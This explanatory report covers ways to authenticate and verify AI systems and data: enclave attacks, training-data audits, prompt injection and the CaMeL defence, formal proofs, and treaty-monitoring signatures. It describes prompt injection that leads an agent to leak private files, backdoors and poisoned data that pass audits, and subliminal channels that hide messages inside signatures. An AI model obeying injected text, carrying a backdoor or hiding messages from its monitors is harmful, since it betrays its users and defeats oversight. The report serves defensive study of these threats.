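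In October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on this kind of protection in Intel and AMD processors, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the machine, because the attacker must fit a small device between the processor and its memory. The parts for Battering RAM cost about $50, and those for the other two less than $1,000. WireTap and TEE.fail exploited the fact that the same data at the same memory location always produces the same encrypted result. By watching these results, the researchers recovered signing keys, which let them forge attestations. With TEE.fail, they could also make AI programs on NVIDIA's chips appear protected when they were not.

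Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside their threat models. This is reasonable if the worry is a remote hacker, or a dishonest employee who can't get into the server room. But it means their security features offer little assurance to a government that wants to know what a rival is running in the rival's own building.

### Proving which data trained a model

A signed training record is of little use if the signer is lying. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check the record. The developer gives an auditor the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

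1. The developer must calculate the random seed for training from the hashes of all the data. The seed sets the model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the data. Changing one bit of the data would change the whole order, so the developer can't invent a different dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.
2. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the data that the developer says came just before it. For a piece of data *d* and a checkpoint *W*, memorisation is *M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on data kept out of training) − (loss on *d*), where loss measures how badly the model predicts. If the average loss is 3.0 throughout and the loss on *d* falls from 3.0 to 2.8 between two checkpoints, *M* jumps from 0 to 0.2, which suggests that the model trained on *d* in between.
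3. The auditor looks for unusually large changes in the parameters between checkpoints, which may come from undeclared data.
4. The auditor repeats the training for suspicious stretches and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints.

The new tests, which cover the first two steps, use 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training when the auditor samples 1 percent of the data. Repeating stretches of training takes additional computing. In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model, the method caught a developer who secretly added 5 percent of a different kind of data to one stretch of training. It can't detect much smaller additions, so it would probably miss 250 poisoned documents. If the developer had unknowingly included those documents in the declared dataset, the model would pass, because the method checks which data the developer used and not whether the data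 was clean.

The auditor also sees all the developer's secrets. In November 2026, *ReplayAudit* (2026) described a similar method for checking fine-tuning by an outside company, but its auditor still needs the checkpoints and data for each stretch of training it repeats. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers avoiding this problem by repeating the training at a data centre that both sides trust.

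A zero-knowledge proof of training could keep the data and the model secret, but it is far too slow for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes for each training step of an image model. At that rate, the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about six months. Proofs are more practical for fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds per step in its smaller setting, or 47 hours for 10,000 steps. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes work on such proofs as still at the prototype stage.

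In Liang and colleagues' faster method, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then picks test questions, and the developer proves how well the model did on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The proof does not establish which data the developer used to train the model, and a model with a backdoor could pass because the auditor's questions are unlikely to contain the trigger.

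### Orders that anyone can write

Even a clean, correctly signed model on a trustworthy machine can follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any emails or web pages it has to read as one sequence of text. The surrounding software adds markers to label each part, and developers train models to give some parts priority. But the markers only influence the model's output, as the rest of the text does, and nothing checks who wrote a sentence before the model acts on it. Prompt injection is therefore partly a failure of authentication, because the model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from text it was only supposed to read.

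Databases used to have a similar problem. A visitor could type a command into a form that asked for a name, and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs a name as a command. Language models have no such separation, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks nearly always got past a defence based on markers.

Signing the inputs helps only a little. Software can check whether an email came from a colleague and discard it if it didn't, but an assistant that reads only signed messages would be useless for most jobs. A verified email may also contain a stranger's text that the colleague forwarded. A more promising approach is to limit what untrusted text can make an agent do. The CaMeL design, for example, keeps such text away from the model that plans the agent's actions.

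Many AI systems look up documents before answering a question, so an attacker may be able to mislead them by planting false documents, without giving them any instructions. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), planting five false documents per question was enough to produce the attacker's answer more than 90 percent of the time. An assistant that summarises intelligence reports could be misled this way even if it followed instructions only from its user.

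### The May 2025 guidance

The main official advice on these problems is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the agency wrote with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It asks organisations to:

- use trusted sources and record where data came from in a signed log that nobody can rewrite;
- hash data in storage and in transit, and check the hashes of anything downloaded;
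- sign the original data and have whoever changes it sign the new version, using signatures that quantum computers can't break;
- process data in secure enclaves;
- consider requiring suppliers of datasets and models to certify that they contain no data known to be compromised;
- stop a training run if the database fails its certificate check.

It also advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't examine it properly. It acknowledges that filtering such data is a "best-effort endeavor", for which nobody can yet prescribe precise methods.

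Two other pieces of advice now look less reliable. The guidance recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, but five months later Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made little difference. The guidance also says that sudden, dramatic changes in a model's performance point to an attack, while slow ones are more likely to come from changes in the world. That distinction may help detect crude tampering, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor caused no visible change in performance until the trigger appeared.

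The guidance is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says only that defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure "are encouraged" to review the guidance. Nobody has to report whether they follow it, so the evidence of uptake is indirect and mixed. NVIDIA signs its models. Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied now come with hashes, but the researchers had asked for the hashes before the guidance existed. Three large datasets released after their paper first appeared still had no hashes when they updated the paper.

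For the air-surveillance system, the unit that labels the training images would hash and sign each image together with its label. The training service would sign a record of the data and code it used, and the developer would sign the whole bundle, including the alert threshold *t*. If the developer signed only the parameters, an intruder could cause false alerts by lowering *t* without changing the parameters. The command post's computer would check the bundle every time it loaded the model, and would accept only images with a valid signature from the sensor and a new counter value. A hostile service would then need to steal a key or break into a machine that signs to swap the training images, the model file or the images sent by the sensor. But it could still bribe someone in the labelling unit to label airliners that have a particular paint scheme as military, so that the system would raise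 a false alert when one flew past. The signatures would still be valid, although they would show investigators whose labels to check.

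## Proving properties of protocols, software and models

A valid signature on the air-surveillance system's software shows who released it and that nobody has altered it since. If the developer forgot a length check before signing, the command post receives software that is authentic but vulnerable. Testers may find the mistake, but they can try only some of the inputs an attacker could send. Formal verification covers all of them by proving mathematically that a model of the system meets a written specification.

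### A model, a specification and a proof

The program that registers visitors to an air base, described earlier, has room in memory for a name of 64 characters. The model is a mathematical description of what the program does at each step. The specification is a condition that must always hold, here that the program never writes outside the space for the name. The proof has two cases. If the name has 64 characters or fewer, the program copies it and it fits. If the name is longer, the patched program rejects it and writes nothing. These cases cover every possible name, so the condition always holds. A tester would have to try more than 10^90 names to cover just those with 64 lower-case letters.

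For the unpatched program the second case fails, which tells the programmer where the vulnerability is.

Real programs have far too many cases to check on paper, so engineers use tools such as Isabelle, Rocq and Lean to write proofs that a computer can check. Anyone who relies on the result still has to trust the checking tool and ask whether the model matches the real system and whether the specification covers what matters. The proof about the visitor program does not show that visitors give their real names, because the specification doesn't cover that. It also does not rule out a faulty memory chip, because the model assumes that memory works.

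### Lowe's attack

Some of the clearest successes of formal verification concern protocols, the fixed sequences of messages that computers exchange. Protocols are short enough to model completely, and even experts misjudge them. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published one that was meant to let two computers prove their identities to each other. It uses nonces, random numbers that each side makes up for a single session. If Alice wants to talk to her bank and each already has the other's public key, there are three messages:

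| Message | From | To | Contents | Who can decrypt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Bank | Alice's nonce *a* and her name | Bank |
| 2 | Bank | Alice | *a* and the bank's nonce *b* | Alice |
| 3 | Alice | Bank | *b* | Bank |

Only the bank can decrypt message 1, so when *a* comes back, Alice concludes that she is talking to the bank. Only Alice can decrypt message 2, so when *b* comes back, the bank concludes that it is talking to Alice.

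The bank's conclusion is wrong. *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) showed how a dishonest user of the same network, here called Ivan, can pose as Alice. The attack begins when Alice opens an ordinary session with Ivan.

| Step | From | To | Contents | Who can decrypt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Ivan | *a* and Alice's name | Ivan |
| 2 | Ivan, posing as Alice | Bank | *a* and Alice's name | Bank |
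| 3 | Bank | Alice, but Ivan intercepts it | *a* and *b* | Alice |
| 4 | Ivan | Alice | The bank's message, unopened | Alice |
| 5 | Alice | Ivan | *b* | Ivan |
| 6 | Ivan, posing as Alice | Bank | *b* | Bank |

Ivan can't read the bank's message in step 3. But Alice is waiting for a reply from Ivan that contains *a* and a new nonce, and the bank's message has that form. When Ivan forwards it to her, she decrypts it and sends him the new nonce. Ivan now knows both nonces, and the bank may accept them as proof that later messages come from Alice. Lowe's example was an order to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account to Ivan's.

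Lowe fixed the protocol by having the bank include its own name in message 2. Alice then sees "Bank" in step 4, where she expected "Ivan", and stops.

According to the teaching note *Description of the Needham Schroeder public key protocol and its attack*, the attack takes only six messages and doesn't require breaking the encryption, yet it took 17 years to find. Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham himself missed it when they analysed the protocol with a formal logic in 1989, because their logic assumed that all participants were honest and the attacker, Ivan, is a participant. In 1995 Lowe could only conjecture that his repaired version was safe. The next year he checked both versions with an automatic tool, which found the attack on the original and no attack on the repaired version.

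### TLS 1.3 and the Tamarin prover

Much protocol analysis now uses a tool called Tamarin. The user describes the protocol as a set of rules and states a property, such as "if the bank finishes a session with Alice, Alice started a session with the bank". Tamarin then searches for any sequence of events that would violate the property. If every possibility ends in a contradiction, the property holds. Otherwise, Tamarin outputs an attack step by step. *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (2025) describes Tamarin's attacker as fully controlling the network, able to intercept every message and build new ones from whatever it has learned. Tamarin sets no limit on the number of sessions or messages, as *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) explains, so its search may never finish unless an expert guides it.

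The best-known result concerns TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most connections to websites. Cas Cremers and colleagues modelled a 2015 draft of the standard in Tamarin. When they added a proposed feature that would let a user log in partway through a session, Tamarin found an attack much like Lowe's. A user who connected to a malicious server could sign a message that the server then used to impersonate the user to another site. The signature covered too little of the conversation to tie it to one session. The TLS working group changed what the user signs, and Cremers and colleagues later proved the main security properties of a near-final draft. The standard came out in 2018, so the repair was much easier than it would have been after billions of devices had adopted the protocol.

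Researchers have also used Tamarin on 5G phone networks and payment cards. But Tamarin assumes encryption is unbreakable, so it can't detect a weak cipher. It also analyses only the protocol's design, so it can't find errors in the code that implements it. *The Secrets Must Not Flow* is one of several efforts to extend proofs about a design to its code.

Few people know how to write a Tamarin model. *MASTA* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that turns an ordinary description of a protocol into a complete model, with one agent writing the security requirements. This could extend the method to many protocols that specialists would not have had time to model. It also introduces a new risk, because an agent could repeat the 1989 mistake of leaving dishonest participants out of the model.

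### Protocols for AI agents

AI agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect to tools such as file systems and web browsers, and the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) to delegate work to one another. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes these two and three similar protocols. It translates their written specifications into formal models and applies up to 11 security checks to each. Of the 55 combinations of protocol and check, 10 passed, 10 did not apply and 35 failed. Tests on real software confirmed 12 of the failures.

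MCP explicitly requires servers to clean tool output before an agent reads it, but the official development kit did no cleaning, and five test injections passed through unchanged. Most failures, however, were omissions in the protocols rather than software breaking a rule. A2A, for example, does not stop an agent from passing on more authority than it received. Whether such an omission is a flaw depends partly on whether one accepts the researchers' list of checks.

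Combining protocols weakened security. Zheng and colleagues checked 43 security requirements on pairs of connected protocols and found violations of 30. Suppose an agent has one tool for fetching web pages and another for reading local files. If the agent obeys a hidden instruction in a web page, it can use the second tool to read a private file and the first to send the contents to the attacker. Both tools work as designed, and neither protocol makes anyone responsible for preventing the combination. Signed identities don't help much because they verify who sent a text, but not whether it is safe to obey. For this reason, the protocol with the strongest signed identities still failed when connected to MCP.

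Zheng and colleagues' checker explored sequences of up to 12 operations. Any violation it found is a real violation in the model, but a pass does not rule out an attack that takes 13 or more operations. A pass is therefore a weaker result than Tamarin's proofs about TLS 1.3.

### A helicopter under attack

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme tested verified software on two aircraft. It began with a red team attacking a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team hijacked the quadcopter easily, partly because its radio link was unencrypted, and broke into the helicopter within an hour. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) states that the attackers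 could then have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

The engineers rebuilt much of the software on seL4, a verified kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program can access. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its developers proved that the code does only what its specification allows. They also proved that a program can never gain more access than its initial configuration gives it, or alter data without permission. On the helicopter, the camera's software kept running on ordinary Linux, but isolated from the rest of the system. The engineers rewrote the critical control and communication software in a language that rules out common memory errors.

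The red team received all the design documents, source code and compiled programs. For the final test, the engineers gave it full control of the camera's compartment, as though it had already broken in. In February 2017 the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, while under attack from the camera software and a virus on a USB device. Two test pilots were on board, according to DARPA. The attacks compromised some subsystems but could not affect the flight. Across the programme, the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft.

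The proofs covered much less than the whole helicopter. Klein and colleagues say the argument connecting the kernel's proofs to the security of the whole system was informal. The network software was unverified, and so was the commercial operating system on the computer that flew the helicopter. The kernel's proofs also do not cover timing channels, in which one program learns a secret by measuring how long another takes. Jamming was out of scope. So were attackers who had stolen an operator's identity, because the aircraft had to obey every authorised command, including one to crash.

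Boeing changed several things together, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs. Splitting the software into compartments and rewriting the worst parts might have stopped the same red team even with an unverified kernel. But a state with years to work could then have kept looking for a kernel flaw that would open every compartment. The proofs make that search much less likely to succeed.

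A compromised camera could still have sent the helicopter false pictures, and seL4 would have delivered them unaltered, so the mission software had to check the data.

### Bounding a neural network

For the air-surveillance classifier, researchers usually try to prove local robustness, which means that small changes to an image do not change its label. For a small number ε, the classifier is robust at an image *x* if it gives the same label to *x* and to every image in which each pixel differs from the same pixel of *x* by at most ε.

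There are far too many such images to test, so a verifier works with ranges instead. Here is a toy classifier with two pixels, *x*1 and *x*2:

*f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*1 − *x*2) + max(0, *x*1 + *x*2 − 0.8)

Each max(0, …) is a neuron, which outputs zero when its input is negative. The software raises an alert if *f*(*x*) is above *t* = 0.7. An image of an airliner has *x*1 = 0.6 and *x*2 = 0.2, so its score is 0.4 and the software raises no alert. Could an adversary trigger an alert by changing each pixel by up to 0.1?

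1. The first pixel lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the second between 0.1 and 0.3.
2. The first neuron's output is therefore at most 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and the second's is at most 0.7 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.2.
3. The score is at most 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. This is above 0.7, so nothing is proved yet. The bound is too loose, because it uses *x*2 = 0.1 for one neuron and *x*2 = 0.3 for the other.
4. The verifier splits the problem. If the second neuron is off, the score is at most 0.6. If it is on, the score is (*x*1 − *x*2) + (*x*1 + *x*2 − 0.8) = 2*x*1 − 0.8, which is also at most 0.6.

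Both cases stay below 0.7, so no change of that size can cause a false alert. But each neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons could produce a billion. The best verifiers compute tighter bounds to avoid most of the splitting, and run many cases at once on graphics chips.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe what these tools could attempt in July 2026. For comparison, the last row of the table below, taken from *AI is rewriting the world's software. Who checks the math?*, gives the size of a publicly released model that helps programmers write proofs.

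| Network | Task | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 |
| Vision transformers | Sorting small photos into ten classes | up to 76,000 |
| CIFAR-100 networks | Sorting small photos into 100 classes | up to 3.8 million |
| VGGNet16 | Sorting larger photos into 1,000 classes | 138 million |
| Leanstral | Writing code and proofs | 120 billion |

VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition, and some of its test cases let the adversary change only a single pixel. Leanstral is about 870 times as large as VGGNet16. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are especially hard to verify. Leanstral is more than a million times the size of the competition's vision transformers, which the organisers had to make unusually shallow and narrow and which labelled only about 60 percent of photos correctly.

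Apart from size, another obstacle is that networks trained to be easier to verify tend to be less accurate. One such network in the competition labelled 83.5 percent of small photos correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0 percent were both correct and robust to changes of 2 brightness steps out of 255. For changes of 8 steps, a similar network labelled 57.2 percent correctly, and 35.5 percent could be proved both correct and robust. An air-warning service could not use a classifier that was wrong that often.

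Verifiers can also be wrong. The tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked the required counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, whose developer had an AI write the code, gave no such answers and solved 3,108 cases, compared with 3,164 for the winner.

### Why nobody can specify an airliner

A robustness proof does not show that the label is right. If the classifier already labels an airliner as military, the proof shows that it will also mislabel slightly altered versions of the image. The proof also covers only images near *x*, and an adversary who repaints an aircraft or photographs it from below changes the image by far more than ε.

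The command post would like to prove that the classifier outputs "airliner" exactly when the image shows an airliner. That proof needs a mathematical condition on pixel values that is true of every picture of an airliner, in any weather and from any angle, and false of everything else. Nobody can write such a condition, and if somebody could, it could be used in place of a trained classifier. An image may not even contain enough information to distinguish a civilian flight from a military one, since the US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft is a modified Boeing 737 and an air force can charter an ordinary airliner to carry troops.

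ACAS Xu does have useful specifications, because its five inputs are quantities such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. Engineers can specify that the network must not recommend a sharp turn when the other aircraft is far away, and a verifier can check this for every combination of values in that range. The rule that MCP servers must clean up tool output is harder to specify, as in the airliner example, because there is no formula for "contains an instruction". Zheng and colleagues could show that the development kit did no cleaning, but they could not have proved that a filter was adequate.

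### Proving the software around the model

An alternative is to leave the model unproved and restrict what it can affect, as the engineers did with the helicopter's camera. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) applies this idea to prompt injection with a system called CaMeL. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the report he requested in his last email.

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find Bob's last email, work out which report he wants and where to send it, fetch the report, send it.
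2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and fills in the name of the report and the address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before each action, the software checks the labels against a policy. If the report is confidential and the address belongs to a stranger, it stops and asks the user.

The planning model never reads the email, so an instruction hidden in it can't add a step to the program. The instruction can still change a value, such as the address, which is why the labels and the policy matter.

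This security makes agents somewhat less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues' agent completed 77 percent of tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office jobs, compared with 84 percent for an agent without the defence. The drop can be much larger with a different model. In *AutoDojo* (2026), an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2 percent of tasks without a defence and 28.1 percent with CaMeL. CaMeL also reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 50.4 to 0.3 percent.

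The guarantee also depends on the settings. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. CaMeL's normal mode let 23.1 percent of them succeed. Its strict mode was the only defence tested that stopped them all. Strict mode also tracks indirect influence, such as when an email's content determines which branch of the program runs.

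Even strict mode enforces only the policy it is given, and a bad policy might allow the confidential report to go to the wrong person. The surrounding software could also contain bugs. CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of the programming language Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's flexibility makes it hard to analyse a plan in advance and prevents strong guarantees about where information flows. Still, the software around the model is fairly small and people can write a specification for it, so engineers could in principle verify it as they verified seL4.

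### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the labour required was enough to rule out formal verification for most organisations. Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction* that the first seL4 proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. That is about half a day of specialist work per line of code. He guessed that only a few hundred people worldwide could write such proofs, and predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream.

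In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude, working with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Each test was turned into a specification that the program must finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on every possible input. Claude then wrote the proofs, which run to about 180 million lines, 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Failed proofs often pointed to bugs, and Claude found hundreds that years of fuzzing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a library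 for reading documents.

*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines of proof about the messaging app Signal. The proofs cover Signal's core cryptographic protections down to individual machine instructions, linking the protocol's design to the code that implements it.

The savings are large but hard to state as a single number. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an AI agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including an implementation of TLS 1.3, along with the proofs. Supervising the agent reportedly took 20 to 40 times less effort than verification by hand. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold saving for translating the proofs in a textbook, which is easier than verifying software in daily use. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*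 (2026) estimates that proving the seL4 kernel again with an existing AI agent would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million in fees. The original proof took 20 person-years, or $4 million at $200,000 a year per specialist. This suggests that verifying a kernel was still expensive in mid-2026, although the estimate assumes that each proof step costs as much as an average benchmark problem.

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specification and in whatever the proof relies on. Anthropic's guarantees apply only to 239 entry points, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of one type of processor, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A library that never crashes may still return the wrong answer. In the project that Vaughan describes, the proofs missed several critical defects. Tolmach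 and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing specifications and choosing the right model are now the bottleneck. Their employer sells help with this work, but the other projects support their claim.

The tools used to run and check verified programs have also had bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by the programmer kirancodes, describes an attack on a verified compression program that revealed a memory overflow in the Lean software that runs it. The proof had assumed that this software was sound. A bug found in Lean's proof checker in 2026 undermined its reliability. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) concludes that a checked proof is still important evidence, but that readers should run some further tests if an AI wrote it. A flaw in a popular proof checker would be valuable to a state attacker because people would trust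 the programs it had approved.

### The debate over guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that an AI system as a whole should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, built from three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then uses the world model to prove that the system meets the specification, or to bound the probability of harm. For example, the guarantee might be that a controller has less than a one in a million chance per year of overloading a power grid.

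The case for the proposal is that testing is weak. A red team can't try everything, and a capable system or a clever adversary may behave well until the test is over. A proof also covers the untested cases. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model only as detailed as the specification requires. Where the model is uncertain, it should allow for too many possible outcomes rather than too few. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents could learn such models from experience in a form that people can analyse mathematically, and cites early work in which researchers measured how far a learned model differed from its environment.

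Critics doubt the world model most of all. Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that a proof is about symbols, and that for the most serious threats nobody has a description of the physical world accurate enough for the proof to apply to it. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for instance, would require a nearly complete model of the human body. Yu's *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) surveys 163 works and finds that even a model that predicts well may not be safe to rely on, because errors can also enter through the sensors, the system's memory or the way it carries out its plans.

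The results of 2026 have weakened the objection that proofs take too much work, but they have done little to answer the objection that proofs need a good world model. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries had one because chip designers publish exactly what each instruction does. No such document exists for aircraft, weather or foreign intelligence services.

Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming too many outcomes rather than too few. The air-surveillance unit could apply this by using a world model in which the adversary can make the classifier output anything. No guarantee about labels would then be possible. Engineers could still prove that the software never sends an alert until the sensor's image has been on the duty officer's screen for ten seconds and the officer has confirmed it, though they could not prove that the officer looked at the image.

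## Authentication between adversaries: from test-ban sensors to AI agreements

The air-surveillance unit could prove to its own commander that no alert leaves the command post until an officer confirms it, because the commander can inspect the computer that runs the software. A rival government, which can't inspect that computer, would have to rely on data from equipment in the unit's possession. The unit would worry about what else that equipment might reveal. American cryptographers spent nearly two decades on this problem for nuclear test bans, and any agreement between rivals to limit AI would raise it again.

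### A sensor on the rival's soil

Suppose two states agree to stop testing nuclear weapons underground. One, the monitor, buries sealed seismic sensors in the territory of the other, the host, to detect explosions. The host controls the ground around the sensors and the cable that carries their readings out. The monitor fears that the host will replace the record of an explosion with one from a quiet day, while the host fears that the sealed equipment also reports other things, such as nearby troop movements.

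Both fears date back to the beginning of arms control. According to the peace research institute SIPRI, Washington regarded promises to disarm without adequate control as empty gestures, while Moscow regarded attempts to verify military activities without disarmament as "tantamount to espionage".

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on a technical answer. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains how the monitor could authenticate readings by encrypting them. The sensor adds a known ending to each reading, for example 16 zeros after a 48-bit number, and encrypts all 64 bits with a secret key. The monitor decrypts the message and accepts it only if the zeros are there. A host who sends a random 64-bit message has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting it accepted. This satisfies the monitor, but the host can't tell what the encrypted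 messages contain.

As a compromise, the monitor could encrypt each message with a new key and give the host that key after the message has gone out. The host could then decrypt its own copy and check that it contains only a seismic reading. The host can't have the key earlier, because it could use the key to encrypt a false reading. This means that if a message contains hidden secrets, the host would discover them only after they had left the country. As with any shared key, a neutral arbiter also couldn't tell which side had made a disputed record.

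With public-key cryptography, the host can use the public key to read and verify every message before passing it on, but cannot create a valid one. Simmons called this message authentication without secrecy. Today the sensor would send its reading unencrypted with a digital signature.

The arbiter still can't rule out forgery, because the monitor built the sensor and may have kept a copy of the private key, which it could use to fake data showing an explosion. Simmons's later paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* solves this by chaining two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. In outline, the host and the monitor each install a signing unit, and a record is accepted only if both units have signed it.

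| Method | Can the host read a message before it leaves? | Can the host forge a message? | Can an arbiter rely on the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption with a secret key | No | No | No |
| Secret key released after each message | No, only afterwards | Not in time to deceive the monitor | No |
| Signature by the monitor's sensor | Yes | No | Only if the monitor kept no copy of the key |
| Signatures by both sides' units | Yes | No | Yes, unless the two sides collude |

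Simmons considered this a complete technical solution, but he assumed that the sensor worked and that anyone who cheated would do so by manipulating its data. A host could instead muffle the shock by exploding its bomb in a large cavern, and the units would correctly sign a faint reading. The solution also did not produce a treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes a ban that would authorise inspectors to investigate events detected by remote sensor stations but was not on track to enter into force.

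### A message hidden in the signature

Simmons had meanwhile discovered, through a plan for counting missiles, that a signature could carry a secret message. In *The history of subliminal channels*, Simmons (1998) recalls that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 American silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviets would have needed signatures that they could verify and the Americans could not forge.

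In the simplest version of the trick, the signing unit has two private keys, and the same public key accepts messages made with either. The unit uses one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. The host decrypts each message, finds the reading it expected and lets it through. The receiver, who knows both private keys, can tell which one the unit used. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify any one of 1,024 silos, so Soviet planners could have learned which ones to target from even a small channel.

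The US never used the plan. According to the blog post *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), Simmons attributed this to the high cost and not to the flaw he had found.

He then found much larger channels in two new signature schemes. J. M. Pollard broke one of the schemes within a week of the conference where Simmons presented the paper. The other, by Taher ElGamal, survived. In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 23 and 5. The sensor's private key is *u* = 7 and its public key is *k* = 5^7 mod 23 = 17. It signs the reading *m* = 13 as follows:

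1. It picks a number *r*, which is supposed to be random, and calculates *x* = 5^*r* mod 23.
2. It finds a number *y* for which *ux* + *ry* = *m* mod 22.
3. It sends *m* with the signature (*x*, *y*).
4. The host checks that *k*^*x* × *x*^*y* mod 23 equals 5^*m* mod 23, which is 21.

The signature is (10, 3) if *r* is 3 and (20, 1) if *r* is 5, and both pass the host's check. But the monitor may have programmed the sensor to choose 3 when no tanks are nearby and 5 when it detects them. Anyone who knows *u* can put the first signature into step 2, which gives 70 + 3*r* = 13 mod 22, and recover *r* = 3. The monitor knows *u* because it installed the private key.

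In a real signature, *r* is hundreds of bits long, and Simmons showed that the hidden message can be as long as the open one. Detecting the hidden message is as hard for an outsider as breaking the signature scheme. Engineers can close this channel by choosing a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, though a rigged sensor could still hide information in the timing of its messages.

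### What an AI agreement would have to check

A test-ban monitor looks for an event that shakes the ground, but an AI training run happens inside a building, on chips that the host owns and also uses for permitted work. A monitor of an AI agreement would need evidence of what the chips calculated, while the host would want to keep nearly everything about the calculation secret.

| What a state might need to prove | What it must hide | Closest method | How it could cheat |
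|---|---|---|---|
| A training run used less than an agreed amount of computing | Weights (the model's parameters), data and code | Records made by the chips or of the cluster's traffic | Train on chips that inspectors don't know about |
| A particular model is the one in use | Weights and users' inputs | Attestation by the processor | Tamper with a processor in its own building |
| A human approved a military action | Targets, methods and staff | Signed approvals | Let software use the officer's key |

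A host that lets a rival install a monitoring device in its data centre has the same fear as the host of a test-ban sensor, that the device could send hidden messages. Suppose the device sends one signature a second and hides 256 bits in each. Leaking a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters this way would take about 2,000 years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take one second, and a target's coordinates would require even fewer bits. The host should therefore worry less about its model weights than about small secrets the device might pick up.

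Agreements on training usually start from a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways of verifying and enforcing such agreements, explains that negotiators can define the threshold as a total number of operations or as a processing speed. Either way, inspectors who know how many chips a state has can estimate what it could do with them. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40 percent efficiency.

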